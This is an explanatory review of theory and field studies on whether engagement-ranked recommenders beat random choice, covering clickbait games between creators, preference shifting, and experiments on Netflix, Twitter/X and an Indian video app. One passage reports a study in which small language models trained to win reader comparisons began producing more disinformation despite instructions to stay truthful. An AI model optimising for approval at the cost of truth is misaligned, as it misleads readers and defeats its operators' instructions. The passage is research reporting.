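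A recommender can also go wrong through algorithmic confounding, because listeners play a style more once the recommender has made them familiar with it. As long as the recommender keeps behaving the same way, its predictions can become very accurate. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium, and it can still be bad for listeners.

A simple formula, which is not Knight's, shows how this compares with random choice. Suppose a listener's enjoyment of a track is 4x(1 − x), where x is the share of their recent listening in that style. Enjoyment is highest when x is one half. A random draw from ten styles gives each a share of 0.1, so average enjoyment is 0.36. A recommender that alternates between two styles scores 1. If it gives 90% of plays to one style and 10% to the other, it scores 0.36, the same as random choice, and any greater concentration scores lower. Overexposure therefore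 pushes a click-trained recommender towards random choice or below it. Random choice also does badly when there are many styles, because the listener never gets to know any of them. With 100 styles, it scores only 0.04.

Knight finds a similar pattern with prediction errors. Moderate error helps listeners by giving them a break from overplayed styles and a chance to hear unfamiliar ones, but too much error hurts them. This supports adding some randomness to recommendations, but not choosing them all at random. Salvador (2026) notes in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that the result comes from a theoretical model, not subscriber data, and that a platform could add variety deliberately instead of relying on mistakes.

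Boredom is visible in behaviour, unlike regret over a clip the user watched to the end. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues extend the bandit problem to "rebounding bandits", in which satisfaction with an item declines after repeated exposure. Zvi and Kaminka (2026), in *Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems*, study sessions that end the first time a user rejects a recommendation. Repeating past successes soon bores people, so their algorithms learn how often each user will accept each item and space out the repeats. The aim is still to make sessions longer. A recommender can reduce boredom by learning more from clicks.

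More worryingly, a recommender may gain by changing what people want. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, the platform earns more from a click when the item is closer to the user's opinion. It can close the gap by choosing different items or by shifting the user's opinion. In the example of the user who starts at −1 and always gets articles at +1, the platform earns 0.80 for the first click and about 0.94 per click once the user's opinion has settled at 0.375. An algorithm that plans for clicks over months is rewarded for this shift, while one that looks only at the next click is not.

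Whether the user has lost anything depends on whether we judge by their original opinion or their current one. The one-sided feed has moved them twice as far on average as random articles would, and they are worse off by their original opinion, but the feed now suits them better than it used to. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh count any departure from the original opinion as a loss, while Knight counts learning to love an unfamiliar style as a gain. Relying on the user's considered judgement only partly settles the question, because the feed may have shaped that judgement too. One possible test is whether people would endorse the change if they knew how it came about.

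The strength of these effects on real platforms is also uncertain. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) turns established psychological theories of preference change into equations and derives testable predictions from them. It does not claim that the equations will fit recommender data well.

### Do choices reveal what people want?

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, which they call revealed preference. On this view, someone who watched nine clips wanted to watch all nine, and a researcher who calls four of them mistakes is replacing the viewer's taste with her own. This is a serious objection, since people may say in surveys that they prefer documentaries because it sounds better, and a platform that set out to correct its users' choices could justify pushing almost anything on them.

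In the example of documentaries and clips, the disagreement depends on how much pleasure, e, each unwanted clip gives that System 2 doesn't count. The clips feed is worth 5 − 4(1 − e) and the random mixture is worth 5 − 0.67(1 − e), so the clips feed is better only if e is greater than 1, the value of the user's time elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues in effect set e to zero. They acknowledge that the user could be described as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, and they choose to side with the long-run self. A critic can give considerable weight to the impulsive self's pleasure, and the clips feed will still do worse than random choice unless people who can't stop watching are spending their time better than they would elsewhere.

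A person's choices can also conflict. Someone may watch nine clips tonight, set a break reminder tomorrow and delete the app next week. *Recommendation and Temptation* cites a study of an online DVD rental service in which the films people put in their queues differed systematically from the ones they watched first. Revealed preference alone is not enough to decide which of these choices to follow.

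*Recommendation and Temptation* responds to the charge of paternalism by arguing that any recommender has to serve one "self" or the other, and that its own design imposes no values from outside. The paper suggests letting users choose at the start between its recommender and one based on engagement, and predicts that they would always choose its own. This prediction is too confident, because it assumes that the deliberate self makes the choice and that the platform has estimated enrichment correctly. Those estimates depend on people giving enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose it, which is also an assumption. Offering the choice is still a good answer to the objection, whichever recommender people choose.

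Engagement can also mislead when every choice is deliberate. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the most useful, it must either be more moreish than the most useful content or have a longer span and a lower value. Suppose people who want to fix a tap could be shown good repair videos, each with a value of 4 and a span of 0.5, or a padded series whose videos each have a value of 2 and a span of 0.8. Neither has any moreishness, so people watch only as much as they want to. On average, they watch 2 good videos and gain 6 units, or watch 5 videos from the padded series and gain 5. They would choose the feed of good videos if they could, but a platform that maximises session length shows them the padded series. Even a random mixture of the two would give them more, at 5.7 units.

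## What happens when creators make content to win clicks?

The comparisons so far assumed a fixed pool of items, but on most platforms the items come from people who want an audience, and what they make depends on how the recommender chooses. A publisher whose accurate headlines keep losing clicks to teasers can start writing teasers. A recommender that ranks by engagement may therefore end up with a different pool of items than one that picks at random.

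Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, analyse competition for clicks as a game between creators. They prove that, under certain conditions, users are worse off with a recommender that maximises engagement than with one that picks at random, once creators have adjusted their content to each.

### The game

Two or more creators each make one item and choose how much effort to put into quality (w_costly) and into gaming tricks (w_cheap), such as a sensational headline or an offensive tone. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Quality makes the item better for users, while tricks make it worse.

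The platform then shows each user one item. A creator gains 1 if the platform shows their item, and bears the cost of making it either way. Users can tell what an item is worth to them before they consume it, and they refuse any item with a utility below zero, which is the value of doing something else. The platform leaves out items the user would refuse, and either ranks the rest by engagement or by quality, or picks one at random.

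In the paper's linear example,

user utility = w_costly − w_cheap/t + α

engagement = w_costly + w_cheap

cost to the creator = w_costly + γ × w_cheap.

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and γ (at least 0 and below 1) is the effort a unit of tricks takes relative to a unit of quality. The baseline α is the utility of an item with neither quality nor tricks. If t and α are both 1, an item with 0.5 units of quality and 1.2 units of tricks has an engagement of 1.7 and a utility of 0.3. Utility in this model corresponds to satisfaction per showing.

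### Why users can do better with random choice

Suppose there are two creators, and t and α are both 1. Under random choice, each creator has an even chance of reaching a user, as long as the user would accept the item. Users would accept an effortless item, and adding quality or tricks would take effort without making the platform any more likely to show it. Both creators therefore make effortless items, and users get α, which is 1.

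Suppose the platform ranks by engagement and tricks are free (γ = 0). If both creators made effortless items, either could add a few tricks and win every user, so the other would add more. They would keep adding tricks until w_cheap reached 1, where the item's utility is zero. Beyond that point, a creator who adds tricks has to add an equal amount of quality to keep the item acceptable, and quality costs money.

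In the Nash equilibrium, no creator can gain by changing only their own content. Each creator picks a level of quality at random between 0 and 1, because the other could beat any predictable level by offering slightly more, and adds exactly as many tricks as users will tolerate. The winning item has 0.67 units of quality on average, but its tricks cancel both that quality and the original 1, so users get no net benefit.

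If tricks take effort, competition between creators removes only part of α. With γ = 0.5, half of all items have no quality but few enough tricks that their utility stays above zero. The more engaging of the two items still wins, and users get an average utility of 0.08. In general, the average with two creators in equilibrium is α(γtα)²/3, as long as γtα is at most 1. Having more creators helps slightly, and with ten, users would get 0.22 in this example.

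The loss can also be small. If tolerance is 5 instead of 1, users get 0.73 under engagement ranking, compared with 1 under random choice. No creator will spend more than 1 to win a prize of 1, so no item has more than 2 units of tricks, and 2 units reduce what such a tolerant user gets by only 0.4.

The theorem applies to the linear example when all users have the same tolerance, and it compares equilibria in which all creators follow the same strategy. Engagement ranking gives strictly lower utility than random choice if α is positive, and both give exactly zero if α is zero or negative. When tricks are free, creators facing random choice have no reason to add them or leave them out, so the result assumes they leave them out. Even a tiny cost would make them do so.

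Unlike the uniform random policy in the earlier comparisons, the random policy here draws only from items with non-negative utility. When α is positive, this restriction makes no difference, because every creator makes an acceptable item anyway. When α is negative, creators must invest just enough to raise an item's utility to zero if they want the platform to show it. If the policy drew from all items, creators would have no reason to invest even that much, and users would refuse the items, or end up worse off if they couldn't tell in advance how good the items were.

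### Two different pools

Creators behave differently under the two policies, so the theorem compares the policies on different items. The equilibrium with γ = 0.5 lets us separate the effect of the ranking from that of the creators' response.

| Creators have adjusted to | Platform shows | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement ranking | Most engaging item | 0.08 |
| Engagement ranking | Random item | 0.25 |
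| Random choice | Most engaging item | 1.00 |
| Random choice | Random item | 1.00 |

Picking the more engaging item out of a given pair accounts for less than a fifth of the total loss. The rest comes from what creators have put in the pool.

Suppose a platform that ranks by engagement runs an experiment in which a small group of users gets random recommendations. Creators keep making items for the main ranking, so the experiment compares the first two rows and shows a gain of 0.17. With free tricks, it would show no difference, because every item in the pool would have a utility of zero. A platform that switched from random choice to engagement ranking would see no harm until its creators reacted.

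Creators' responses can also stop engagement ranking from maximising engagement. In the fixed pool that Besbes and colleagues study, a platform that maximises engagement gets the most engagement possible. But Immorlica and colleagues prove that when tricks are free and users fall into many groups with well-separated tolerances for them, ranking by engagement produces less engagement than ranking by quality. A creator can then realistically compete for only one small group at a time, so has little reason to invest in quality. If all users are alike, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking.

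### Quality and tricks rise together

The model predicts that creators who use more clickbait tricks will also offer more quality, rather than some creators specialising in good items and others in clickbait. This is because users put up with tricks only in items that are good enough to make up for them. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when tricks take effort and all users are alike, an item with more tricks never has less quality than one with fewer. When users differ, the same holds among the items aimed at each group, but not necessarily across all items.

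They looked for this pattern in survey data from an audit of Twitter, in which 1,730 participants answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised and chronological feeds. They used the number of favourites a tweet had received as a proxy for its quality, and the reader's rating of how angry its author seemed, from 0 to 4, as a proxy for its use of tricks. The table gives the rank correlations between the two.

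| Feed | All tweets | Political | Non-political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-based | 0.131 | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| Chronological | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.004 |

All the correlations are positive but weak, and all but the last are statistically significant. In the engagement-based feed, the correlation is higher for all tweets together than for political or non-political tweets alone, which suggests that it arises partly because political tweets are both angrier and more popular.

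The larger problem is that favourites are themselves a form of engagement. If people favourite angry tweets because they share the anger, the correlation will be positive even if angry tweets are no better than others. Immorlica and colleagues also report positive correlations for many other emotions, including pleasant ones that readers presumably don't mind, as we would expect if emotional tweets simply attract more favourites. The data are therefore consistent with the theorem but provide only a weak test of it.

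In Lu and colleagues' news study, low-quality stories had more tempting titles, which suggests the opposite. But this isn't a clean test either, because exaggerated headlines counted towards the low-quality label.

### When tricks become more expensive

In the model, making tricks harder to use lowers the average quality of what users consume, even if the platform does this to help them. The table shows the item a user sees when two creators compete and t and α are both 1, calculated from the paper's equilibria.

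| Policy | Quality | Tricks | User utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement ranking, γ = 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Engagement ranking, γ = 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.32 | 0.02 |
| Engagement ranking, γ = 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Engagement ranking, γ = 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Quality ranking | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Creators put in only as much effort as winning clicks is worth to them. If tricks take no effort, creators put all of it into quality, which makes users accept more tricks. Less effort is left for quality when the tricks themselves are hard to produce.

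Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms may improve quality by publishing how their rankings work, since creators would no longer need to work out what to exploit. But the last column moves in the opposite direction. As tricks take more effort, users consume less quality but are better off, because the items contain fewer tricks. Making tricks easier would be an improvement only to someone who valued quality apart from its benefit to the users who consume it, for example because well-checked posts also benefit people who never read them.

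Platforms have mostly tried to make tricks less rewarding. The business news site Verdict expects new rules at X to make frequent clickbait-style posting less viable as a source of revenue. It also notes that on 14 July 2025 Meta announced measures against unoriginal content on Facebook. If such rules work like a higher γ, the model predicts that users will gain modestly and quality will fall. Ranking by quality does much better than either, and better than random choice, but it requires a measure of quality that creators can't fake.

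### When users differ in tolerance

The theorem no longer holds once users differ, as a second example shows. This example recasts the moreishness and span of Kleinberg and colleagues' model as tricks and quality. It has two creators, who can use tricks for free, and half the users have almost no tolerance for tricks.

If the other half are only slightly more tolerant, engagement ranking can beat random choice. With a tolerance of 0.13 for that half, the paper's formula puts average utility at least 12% higher than under random choice. Creators who target the less tolerant users have to make items good enough to satisfy them. The more tolerant users get the same items and mind the tricks less. The less tolerant users get almost no utility under either policy.

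If the second group's tolerance is 0.5 or more, creators do better by making separate items for the two groups. The more tolerant users then usually see items with as many tricks as they will accept, and engagement ranking gives at most three-eighths of the utility of random choice. The paper doesn't establish which method is better between these cases, so either could be better for real users.

### Can users see the tricks coming?

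As the authors acknowledge, users in the model judge every item correctly before consuming it, so their utility never falls below zero and a creator can't attract them with tricks alone. Neither protection holds if a misleading title causes users to misjudge an item.

If neither users nor the platform could detect tricks, creators would have no reason to invest in quality, because tricks raise engagement with less effort. With two creators, t and α at 1 and γ at 0.5, the winning item would have no quality and an average of 1.33 units of tricks, so users would lose 0.33 per showing, while random choice would still give them 1. Assuming that users or the platform can detect tricks therefore favours engagement ranking in the comparison with random choice.

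### Is effortless content worth anything?

The assumption that α is positive favours random choice, which gives creators no reason to improve their content. The assumption is plausible where people post for their own reasons, such as sharing holiday photographs with friends, but much less plausible for investigative journalism or a well-made documentary.

Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, make the opposite assumption. In their model, an item's quality is the creator's ability multiplied by their effort, and watching any item takes some of the viewer's attention. An item made without effort has zero quality, so it isn't worth the attention it takes. If exposure didn't depend on quality, no creator would make an effort, and viewers would have nothing worth watching. The model doesn't include ways for creators to game the recommender,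 so it leaves out the main reason to distrust engagement.

Their optimal policy for a platform funded by advertising sometimes recommends items that the viewer would be better off skipping. The extra exposure gives the creator a reason to work harder, which improves the item for everyone else who sees it. Immorlica and colleagues rule out such recommendations by assumption. If these recommendations are worthwhile, a low satisfaction score for a single showing may understate its benefit to users as a whole. However, the platform in the model makes them to earn advertising revenue, and when it knows viewers' tastes exactly, it can show enough advertisements to cancel the viewers' entire gain.

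Even weak selection may give creators a reason to invest in quality. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026) compares a policy that always shows the best item with one that picks at random from all but the worst. Suppose there are three creators, a unit of quality costs 1, and having an item shown is worth 1 to its creator. In equilibrium, users get an average quality of 0.6 under the first policy, 0.4 under the second, and zero under pure random choice. Excluding only the worst item thus achieves two-thirds of the quality that always showing the best does, provided the platform can tell which item is worst.

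### More items instead of better ones

Each creator in *Clickbait vs. Quality* makes exactly one item. If creators can make as many as they like, random choice rewards volume, because someone who posts nine of the ten items in a pool gets 90% of the showings. Suppose a carefully made item gives users 1 unit of utility and a mass-produced one gives 0.1. With nine mass-produced items for each careful one, random choice gives users an average of 0.19. Excluding items with negative utility doesn't help, because the mass-produced items have positive utility.

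Ranking by early engagement doesn't necessarily solve this. *After One-Click Video* (2026) models platforms that show each new video to a small trial audience and promote those that score well. Some producers study which measures count and make videos that just pass. In the paper's toy model, if new content grows threefold and all the added videos are of this kind, the share of good videos in the top layer of the pool falls to about 7%. That figure depends on the model's invented settings. The paper's historical example of the mechanism is Demand Media, a company that used algorithms to find search terms with high advertising prices.

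Generative AI makes it even easier to produce content in volume. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) studies platforms that pay creators a fixed amount when their content is valuable enough. It proves that, in equilibrium, no creator strictly prefers making content by hand. No payment scheme of this type can prevent the AI model from distorting the mix of content on the platform unless the model perfectly reproduces the range of content it was meant to learn.

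Effort may also never settle when creators build on each other's work. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) gives an example with two creators. The second finds effort worthwhile only if the first is also making an effort, but the first stops once the second starts. The second then stops too, and the cycle begins again.

### Do creators respond to these incentives?

Exposure is a reasonable stand-in for what creators want. Chen and colleagues cite evidence from Reddit that anonymous contributors respond strongly to attention even when they have little chance of earning money from it. Some platforms also pay for exposure. According to PPC Land, X now bases its payments to creators only on how often paying subscribers see their posts in the home feed, and no longer on total engagement. This is close to the model's prize for having an item shown. Creators on X still have an incentive to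 use tricks, because its ranking still uses predicted engagement to decide which posts people see.

Techpoint Africa's *Nigerian creators are turning to rage-bait to cash in on X* describes a wave of "engagement farming" in Nigeria after X began sharing advertising revenue, and reports that X has started to clamp down on it. Rage-bait, which provokes readers into reacting, fits the model's definition of a trick. We can't tell from a press report how much of the engagement farming was caused by the payments.

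In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran a controlled test with language models as the creators. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote social media posts about news articles. Another model played 20 readers with different personalities, who chose between pairs of posts, and the researchers trained the writing models on the winning posts. One training method also taught the models to predict readers' comments. After this training, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with those of its untrained version, but the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, even though it was instructed to stay truthful.

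After the same training, Llama's posts won 52.4% of comparisons, but its rate of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The abstract gives only the Qwen figure for disinformation on social media. Across all the tasks, which also included sales pitches and election campaigns, harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. No real readers judged the social media posts, and the study doesn't measure what readers would have gained from them. It does show that a writer trained only on which posts readers prefer can start producing harmful content that nobody asked for, though it doesn't always.

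Creators who compete for recommendations also respond to the recommender's errors. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) simulates creators who compete on the platform's estimate of what users like, while users' welfare depends on what they actually like. Platforms often accept some bias in such estimates to reduce random error. If the pool of content is fixed, a biased estimate only makes the platform recommend the wrong items. When creators compete on that estimate, they also have a reason to make more of those items, so the platform has a stronger reason to reduce bias, even if its estimates become noisier.

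## What have studies of real platforms found?

In a forum discussion of whether recommenders serve their users, an engineer who works on Netflix's recommender objected that people would certainly prefer what Netflix and YouTube suggest to videos chosen uniformly at random. If so, beating random choice is too easy a test to be useful. Another participant was less sure, having tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more time on the site than intended.

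The engineer is surely right about a random draw from everything on YouTube. A random pick from a shortlist is harder to beat. A platform could test whether its recommender does better by giving some users random picks from a known candidate pool and asking them how satisfied they are. No published experiment appears to have done this on a live platform. Trials with random recommendations have measured how much people use the service, while studies that asked users what they wanted have mostly compared ranked feeds with chronological ones.

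### Random recommendations on Netflix and an Indian video app

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimate what would happen if Netflix chose its recommendations at random. Most of the team worked at Netflix. They fitted a model of viewing to data on two million American users and about 7,000 titles. In the model, a user watches either one title or nothing each day, and is more likely to choose a title if Netflix recommends it. The team then replaced the recommendations in the model and counted how often users would still watch something.

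| Recommendations | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Netflix's current system | – |
| Matrix factorisation (a standard method from about 2015) | −4% |
| Most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

These results are simulated, but the team checked the model against a real experiment. For five weeks, Netflix showed certain categories of title more often to eight groups of about a million users each. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with their actual choices.

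In the simulation, random recommendations reduced engagement on Netflix by only 16%, partly because other parts of the service stayed the same, including search and the row of programmes users had already started. Zielnicki and colleagues think the real loss would be larger, since people would come to trust the recommendations less.

The study also separates Netflix's knowledge of users' tastes from the effect of recommending a title. It compares how likely people are to watch a title that Netflix recommends to them with how likely the average user is to watch it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference arises because Netflix picks people who were already more likely to watch the title, and 42% because those people respond more strongly to the recommendation. The remaining 7% is the effect that the recommendation would have on any user. The recommender therefore has information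 about what people will choose to watch.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a separate field experiment at Netflix, in which a better recommender increased viewing of both films and television series. The paper attributes the increase to the new system replacing some very popular titles with moderately popular ones that suited the user better.

Neither result shows whether viewers were more satisfied. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about the benefit to users, because the effect on welfare depends on why people watched more. The engineer also argued that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not hours watched, so its interests match its customers' as long as people pay for what they want. Paying every month is probably a more considered choice than starting another episode. But a subscription covers the whole catalogue,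 so someone may keep paying for a few favourite series even if they find the recommendations a nuisance.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) also reports an experiment with random recommendations, run on an Indian social media app similar to TikTok, which Kalra calls TipTop. From February to December 2023, about two million users received randomised feeds, while six million others kept the usual ranking. The main analysis covers 231,814 active users of the Hindi version.

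In the first month, users with random feeds spent 35% less time on the app (about four and a half hours instead of seven) and viewed 14% fewer posts. If both figures describe the same users, they spent about a quarter less time per post, as we would expect if the posts interested them less. Kalra interprets the drop in use as a sign that people value personalisation because it saves them from searching for posts they like.

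However, in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive viewing, users can be better off despite a fall of this size. In the example of documentaries and moreish clips, replacing the clips-only feed with a random mixture shortened sessions by 37% and left users better off. In the example where the sources differed only in how long people wanted to keep watching, the same change shortened sessions by 33% and left them worse off. Kalra's 35% falls between the two. We can't tell from usage data alone which example is closer to TipTop.

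Kalra surveyed more than 8,000 users, but mainly about their time on other apps and their political attitudes. The users who had seen the most abusive posts before the experiment then viewed 23% fewer posts and reported spending more time on other platforms. Whether this shift benefited them depends on what those platforms showed them.

Her data also show how random choice can serve some people badly. She was mainly interested in "toxic" posts, especially those attacking India's Muslim minority. Random feeds reduced exposure to these posts by 27% on average, and by 49% among users who had previously seen the most. But users who had seen the fewest went from 10 a month to 13, because the app no longer chose posts to match their tastes.

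TipTop ranks posts using a list of numbers that represents each user's tastes. For users given the random feed, it replaced this list with a random one close to the average user's. They therefore saw roughly what an average user would see, rather than a uniform draw from the two million Hindi posts that appear each day. A uniform draw might have driven more people away. Only 1% of users got random feeds, so creators had no reason to change what they made.

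### Asking readers about random and personalised articles

One experiment both used random recommendations and asked people about the benefit, although it took place in an online survey. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes what people "actually" want to read from what they would "ideally" want to read. For example, someone might be drawn to political gossip but wish they preferred careful reporting.

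The researchers first asked 898 people to rate 52 news articles on both questions, and used the answers to train two recommenders. Based on a new reader's responses to 42 of the articles, one recommender predicted the reader's actual preferences for the other ten, and the second predicted the reader's ideal preferences. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants each got one recommendation, chosen from the ten by the "actual" recommender, the "ideal" recommender or a random draw.

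Both recommenders did significantly better than the random draw on every measure, including whether people felt better off after reading and whether they thought their time was well spent. This result is the most direct support for the engineer's view. The pool was small and its items were similar, which made the random draw harder to beat.

The two recommenders often picked the same article. The next table covers the 2,504 participants for whom they would have picked different articles. All ratings use a seven-point scale.

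| Outcome | "Actual" recommender | "Ideal" recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The "actual" recommender was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal, and the "ideal" one to suggest tips on personal finance. People chose the "actual" recommender's suggestions more often and enjoyed them more, but they felt less well off afterwards and were slightly less inclined to come back. Participants were not asked directly about regret, but regret would produce this pattern, and an operator who recorded only clicks or enjoyment would miss it.

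The first row also bears on the engineer's claim, though the paper doesn't discuss this. Participants chose between the recommended article and an unseen one that the researchers would pick at random from the ten. When the "actual" recommender made the suggestion, 48% of people chose the random article, and 60% did when the "ideal" recommender made it. Some may have been curious about what they would get. Still, people don't prefer a personalised suggestion to a random one as reliably as the engineer supposed, even when the suggestion would have benefited them on average.

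The choice rates also complicate the case for the "ideal" recommender. All participants read the recommended article, whichever option they had chosen, so the ratings measure what people get from an article when they read it. On a real feed, people who decline an article get nothing from it. If we treat a rating of 1 as no benefit, the "actual" recommender gives 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14 points of feeling better off per article shown, and the "ideal" one gives 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16, which is almost the same. For time well spent, the "actual" recommender scores higher, at 1.49 against 1.30. These results depend on which rating we count as zero benefit, and a higher one would favour the "ideal" recommender.

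The "actual" recommender that Khambatta and colleagues tested learned from people's statements about what they wanted to read, which are more deliberate than clicks. A recommender trained only on clicks, which they did not test, might therefore have done worse against the random draw.

### Ranked feeds and chronological feeds

Many social media platforms can show users posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. This chronological feed is a common baseline because it ignores predicted engagement. It resembles a random draw from those accounts' posts, since when a post was made has little to do with how good it is, although accounts that post often take up more of the feed. It is a much stronger baseline than a random draw from the whole platform, because users chose the accounts.

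In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological feed (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). They recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X), who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from, and said for each one whether they wanted Twitter to show them similar tweets.

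Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets the ranking chose, by 0.06 standard deviations. If ratings were normally distributed, a tweet from the ranked feed would be rated higher than one from the chronological feed in about 52 of 100 random pairings. For political tweets, the ranked feed did worse by 0.18 standard deviations, which corresponds to being rated higher in about 45 of 100 pairings. Both differences are statistically significant. They suggest that the ranking was better than recency at choosing non-political tweets and worse at choosing political ones.

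When the ranking selected political tweets, readers judged their authors to be angrier by 0.75 standard deviations and felt angrier themselves by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all topics, the ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side. They made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also a little happier. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their systems keep users coming back.

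In Twitter's own experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. But the ranking matched users' stated preferences only slightly better overall, and it matched them less well for politics. The theory predicts this gap between engagement and satisfaction, but the gap was small, and on average the ranked feed did no worse than its baseline.

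The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the ranked feed. Most of that improvement came from leaving out tweets by the reader's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. When people reflect on what they want to see, they may choose a feed that agrees with them.

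The audit has several limitations. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also rated twenty tweets one after another, whereas people scrolling through a feed pass over most tweets. More importantly, the ranking had already influenced the chronological feed. Twitter's recommendations had helped people decide whom to follow, and people who posted tweets had spent years learning what the ranking rewarded. As in the model of creators by Immorlica and colleagues, comparing two ways of choosing from the same pool misses the harm that the ranking has already done to the pool.

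Other researchers have changed people's feeds for weeks at a time. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative. The experiment involved nearly 5,000 users, and Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) reports that the change in opinions persisted after people went back to the chronological feed. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects from switching off the algorithm. Milli and colleagues note that one of them measured hostility towards the other party between two weeks and three months after the start and found no significant effect of the ranking.

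These longer experiments show how a feed affects people's behaviour and opinions better than a one-off survey does. But engagement-based ranking is designed to increase engagement, so an increase doesn't show that people are more satisfied, and a change in political opinion doesn't measure satisfaction either. The lasting effects of the algorithm also suggest a problem for short experiments, because people who switch to a chronological feed are still influenced by the algorithmic feed they used before.

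### Replies and stated values on X

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied whether X promotes posts that fit its users' values. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and asked them how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and societal security. A browser extension collected the participants' chronological "Following" feed and ranked "For You" feed, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that each post expressed.

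The researchers then looked only at posts from accounts that people followed and measured which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed. For each participant, they correlated how important each of the 19 values was to that person with how strongly the ranking promoted it. A correlation of 1 would mean the ranking favoured the values in exactly that person's order of importance.

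| Correlation with stated values | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion by the ranking | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts they liked | – | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | – | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | – | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People followed accounts that broadly matched their values, with an average correlation of 0.302 between what they cared about and how often those values appeared in those accounts' posts. The ranking then tended to favour the posts that matched less well. By this measure, it did worse than a random draw from the followed accounts, which would favour no value over another. A second study by the same team found a similar result for Democrats (−0.199) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.037).

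Epstein and colleagues think replies explain much of this. People like and repost things they agree with, but they often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies in the study, yet X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At 27 times, and with reposts weighted the same as likes, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total weight. A Democrat who argues with posts from the other side would then be shown more of them.

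This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. The data on individual behaviour are also limited to 961 labelled actions by 149 people, which would include only about 65 replies if the same 6.8% share applies. According to the paper, future work needs to test the mechanism causally, with more data.

A post can also conflict with someone's values without leaving them dissatisfied. A reader who cares about protecting nature may be glad to have seen and answered a post in favour of a new coal mine. Participants thought the ranking matched their values better than it did. They may not have noticed the mismatch, or it may have bothered them less than one would expect from the correlation.

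X may have changed since. In August 2026, its former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed to users that the system had once favoured replies and said that it no longer did. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that he called the reply prediction the largest cause of rage-bait. He said that X had recently multiplied that prediction's weight by 15 for posts by friends, and that rage-bait had fallen by an order of magnitude. This is the company's account, and he gave no data to support it. If he is right, a platform can keep using replies to rank posts as long as it distinguishes conversations with friends from arguments with strangers.

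### From clicks to time spent

Platforms have long known that clicks are a poor guide to user satisfaction. YouTube says this is why it added watch time, the length of time a video plays, in 2012. The equivalent for articles and posts is dwell time, the time between opening an item and leaving it. Milli and colleagues note that in 2023 Twitter's ranking counted lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes as engagement, and that TikTok reportedly predicted how long users would watch each video.

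Both measures use information from after the click, so they can identify items that people open and immediately abandon. But they also introduce new errors, which four hypothetical videos illustrate.

| Video | Click rate | Length | Average time watched | Share watched | Watch time per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading teaser | 0.40 | 5 minutes | 15 seconds | 5% | 6 seconds |
| Repair guide | 0.10 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 80% | 24 seconds |
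| Rambling livestream | 0.10 | 2 hours | 20 minutes | 17% | 120 seconds |
| Prank clip | 0.30 | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 100% | 3 seconds |

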